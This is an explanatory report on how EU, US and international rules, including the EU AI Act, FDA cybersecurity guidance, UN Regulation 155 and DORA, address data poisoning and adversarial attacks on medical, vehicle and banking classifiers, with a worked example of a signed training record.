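Tests for ordinary changes don't show whether a model can resist attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes changes in a model's output caused by an adversary from those with natural causes, such as a shift in the data. Article 15 of the Act also covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. A test showing that a classifier still works with a new scanner helps show compliance with the paragraph on faults, but not with the one on attacks.

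### Dates and exemptions

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

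| System | Position under the AI Act | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray classifier | High-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it | 2 August 2028 |
| Traffic-sign recogniser | Vehicle law applies instead, and will have to reflect the Act's requirements | No fixed date |
| Card-fraud scorer | Not high-risk if its main purpose is to detect fraud | None |
| Loan-scoring model, for comparison | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

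Older systems don't have to meet Article 15 until their design changes significantly. For example, a supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of a classifier in July 2028 can go on selling the same model under this exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The regulation's explanation of this rule doesn't mention retraining, so a supplier that retrains its model every month shouldn't rely on the exemption.

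Makers of medical devices can't yet be sure how much of Article 15 of the EU AI Act will apply to them, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where product laws already give equal protection and can replace parts of the Act.

William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* describes draft guidelines that the Commission published on 19 May 2026. They exempt a system from the high-risk category if its main purpose is to detect fraud. A bank that used the same system mainly to decide who gets a loan would lose the exemption. Models that assess risk or set prices for life and health insurance are not exempt, even if they also look for fraud.

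For cars, the European Commission's *Article 109* adds a sentence to the EU's vehicle safety regulation. It requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components. Carmakers will have to follow only those detailed rules.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk medical devices before sale. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026, is non-binding guidance that explains a binding law, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software and can connect to the internet. Their makers must have processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and failing to do so is a prohibited act. They must also submit a software bill of materials and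 a plan for handling weaknesses found after sale.

The FDA recommends that medical device makers prepare a threat model that covers suppliers, manufacturing, updates and the device's retirement. It advises them to assume that an attacker controls the hospital's network. It also recommends penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, and fuzz tests, which feed the software malformed inputs. Makers should report how independent the testers were and repeat the tests after release, for example once a year.

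The FDA also advises device makers to judge a weakness by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents can't give a reliable probability. This approach suits poisoning, since hospitals have no documented attacks to count. But a device can pass all these tests and still contain a backdoor, because the model file may be exactly the one the supplier intended to install.

A separate draft from January 2025 gives advice on that problem. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, it names data poisoning and altered inputs, and recommends hashes on training data, adversarial training and continuous monitoring. The draft still had no legal or practical force on 22 October 2026, when Espinosa reviewed its status in *FDA AI Medical Device Guidance*.

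The law firm Hogan Lovells has seen a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning, even for products whose only connection is a USB port. The firm also points to AAMI CR515:2025, a report from a medical-device standards body that lists 15 types of threat to machine-learning devices. The FDA has formally recognised the report.

A developer should also plan how to recover from an attack. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers optional plans for changes that the agency can authorise in advance. Without such a plan, a supplier that has to retrain a poisoned classifier must first work out whether the new version needs another FDA submission, while hospitals wait.

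### Vehicles and banks

UN Regulation 155 applies to carmakers in the EU and other places that have adopted it, but not in the United States. The manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity across the company. For each vehicle type, it must assess the risks (including those from suppliers), test its security measures, and monitor for attacks after sale. It must report to the approval authority at least once a year.

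The regulation's list of example threats concentrates on servers, communication links, software updates and data stored in the vehicle. It doesn't specifically mention poisoned training data or stickers on road signs. A carmaker therefore has to add both to its own risk assessment.

The voluntary standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to analyse threats to a vehicle, and many carmakers use it to help show that they comply with Regulation 155. ISO/PAS 8800, also voluntary and published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how developers manage their datasets. It deals mainly with errors rather than deliberate attacks.

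Banks in the EU have been subject to the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) since January 2025. It requires them to assess risks to their computer systems, test those systems, watch for anomalies and control their technology suppliers. A bank must send its first notification within four hours of classifying an incident as major and within 24 hours of discovering it. It is unclear whether slowly poisoning a fraud-scoring model's training data would count as an incident, because a gang can do this through its own purchases without breaking into any system.

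Model-risk guidance applies more directly to the scoring model. The US Federal Reserve's SR 11-7 established the approach in 2011, and the Bank of England's SS1/23 has applied to many larger UK banks since May 2024. Both describe independent validation, checks on data quality and continuing comparison of predictions with outcomes. Neither is a statute, but supervisors can press a bank to fix shortcomings. Validators usually check whether a model is wrong, and a bank has to check separately whether someone has manipulated it.

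| Rules | Threat model | Data provenance | Testing against manipulation | Monitoring | Incident reports | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Risk assessment | Yes, where relevant | Where appropriate | Yes | Yes, though device law covers most medical incidents | From 2027 or 2028 |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance and section 524B | Recommended | Software components only | Penetration and fuzz tests recommended | Plan required for cyber devices | Under other device rules | Section 524B only |
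| FDA draft on AI devices | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Proposed | Under other device rules | No |
| UN Regulation 155 | Risk assessment | No, but covers supplier risks | Yes, for the vehicle's security measures | Yes | At least yearly | Yes, where adopted |
| DORA | Risk assessment | No | Yes, for computer systems | Yes | Within hours if major | Yes, in the EU |
| Bank model-risk guidance | No | Data quality and suitability | Validation, not attacks | Yes | No | No |

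### Technical standards

A developer who follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to have met the part of the law it covers. For Article 15, this would remove much of the argument about what is "appropriate". The standards are late, which is one reason for the postponement. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the Commission must now request unified standards, so that a company can meet both the AI Act and the law covering its product by following one set.

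Several bodies have issued or drafted relevant documents since the start of 2025:

- **ETSI**, a European standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI as a technical specification in April 2025 and had turned them into a European Standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. Its 13 principles run from design to disposal and cover poisoning, supply chains and records of where data came from.
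- **CEN and CENELEC**, which the Commission asked to write the standards for the AI Act, have been drafting one on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282.
- **ISO and IEC** had a guide to security threats against AI systems, ISO/IEC 27090, in draft in 2025. That July they published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems.
- **NIST** followed its 2025 taxonomy of attacks with a preliminary draft in December 2025 that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Work on matching security controls began the same year.

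The ETSI and NIST documents are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. An ISO certificate for an AI management system shows that an organisation has procedures and follows them, but not that a particular model resists attack. For now, a developer can use a checklist such as Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, which includes documented error rates and reports of tests under difficult conditions.

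### Whether privacy law hides poisoning

Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law protects attackers as well as patients. Their clearest example is the hypothetical group of recruits who visit clinics with scripted symptoms. Each visit looks ordinary, so a hospital can find the pattern only by comparing many patients. They say the US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restrict that comparison, so the hospital would have to justify it with evidence that only the comparison could provide.

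Abtahi and colleagues weaken this argument themselves by acknowledging that both laws allow processing for purposes such as health care operations and legitimate security interests. They describe the remaining difficulties as operational. Hospitals have to write a monitoring procedure, record their legal grounds and avoid discriminating against any group of patients. Many prefer not to run large searches because they fear breaking the rules.

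Privacy law requires some of these protections. HIPAA's security rule requires hospitals to protect electronic records from improper alteration and to examine activity in the systems that hold them. The GDPR requires appropriate security for personal data, including protection of its integrity. It also restricts automated decisions that significantly affect a person, but leaving a suspicious record out of a training set would rarely count as one if the patient is treated as usual.

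The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets developers use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, which could reveal that a model misses pneumonia in one ethnic group. But they can't pass the data to anyone else under this provision, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. An investigator looking for the person who planted the records would need other legal grounds to keep them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation.

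Hospitals can also compare patterns without exchanging records. Suppose 300 recruits spread their visits over ten hospitals and all use the same unusual phrase, which normally appears in 100 records per hospital. Each hospital now counts about 130. Chance typically moves a count of 100 by about 10, so the rise is three times the usual variation. A hospital that checks thousands of phrases will see many rises of that size by chance. The ten counts add up to 1,300, compared with a normal total of 1,000. Chance typically moves that total by only about 32, so the combined rise is more than nine times the usual variation.

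The hospitals have shared ten numbers and no patient records. They do have to count the same phrases, and very small counts could identify someone. Investigators would still need individual records to find out who the recruits were, so the hospitals should agree on the legal grounds for access before an incident. Privacy law can slow an investigation that crosses institutions or borders, but it isn't a good reason for a hospital not to screen its own training data.

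### One signed record for three regulators

Suppose the supplier of the X-ray classifier signs this record when it finishes training a new version. The test results are invented.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Data | 5,000 X-rays from two named hospitals, with the hash of the signed manifest |
| Labels | Taken from written reports, with the name of the labelling software and its version |
| Screening | 97 images flagged, of which a radiologist corrected 48 and kept 49 |
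| Model | Hashes of the finished file and of the pretrained network it started from |
| Poisoning test | With 50 new false labels in a copy of the data, missed pneumonia rose from 8% to 9% |
| Altered-input test | With changes of one grey level per pixel, accuracy fell from 92% to 61% |
| Testers | Names, dates, signatures and relationship to the developers |

The supplier must report the classifier's poor result on altered X-rays. It can also state that the classifier's software rejects any X-ray without a valid signature from the scanner, and include a test of that check.

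In the EU, the record would supply several parts of the technical file that the European Commission's *Annex IV* describes. These include where the data came from, how it was labelled and cleaned, any pretrained systems, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The carmaker and the bank can keep the same kind of record for photographs and payments, with attacks suited to each.

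| Regulator | What the record helps to show | What the regulator would still ask for |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, for the X-ray classifier | The developer considered poisoning and altered images, and tested for them | Threat model of the whole device and its network, penetration tests, software bill of materials, update plan and clinical results |
| Vehicle approval authority, for the sign recogniser | The risk assessment covers training data and altered signs | Certificate for the company's security management, evidence on suppliers, tests in the vehicle and plans for monitoring cars on the road |
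| Bank supervisor, for the fraud scorer | The bank knows where its data came from and has tried to manipulate the model | Independent validation, losses and wrongly refused payments over time, supplier contracts, a fallback and an incident procedure |

Each regulator would also need to know that the record describes the model in use. The regulator can confirm this from the hash of the finished file, but only until the next retraining, when the developer has to repeat the tests and sign a new record.
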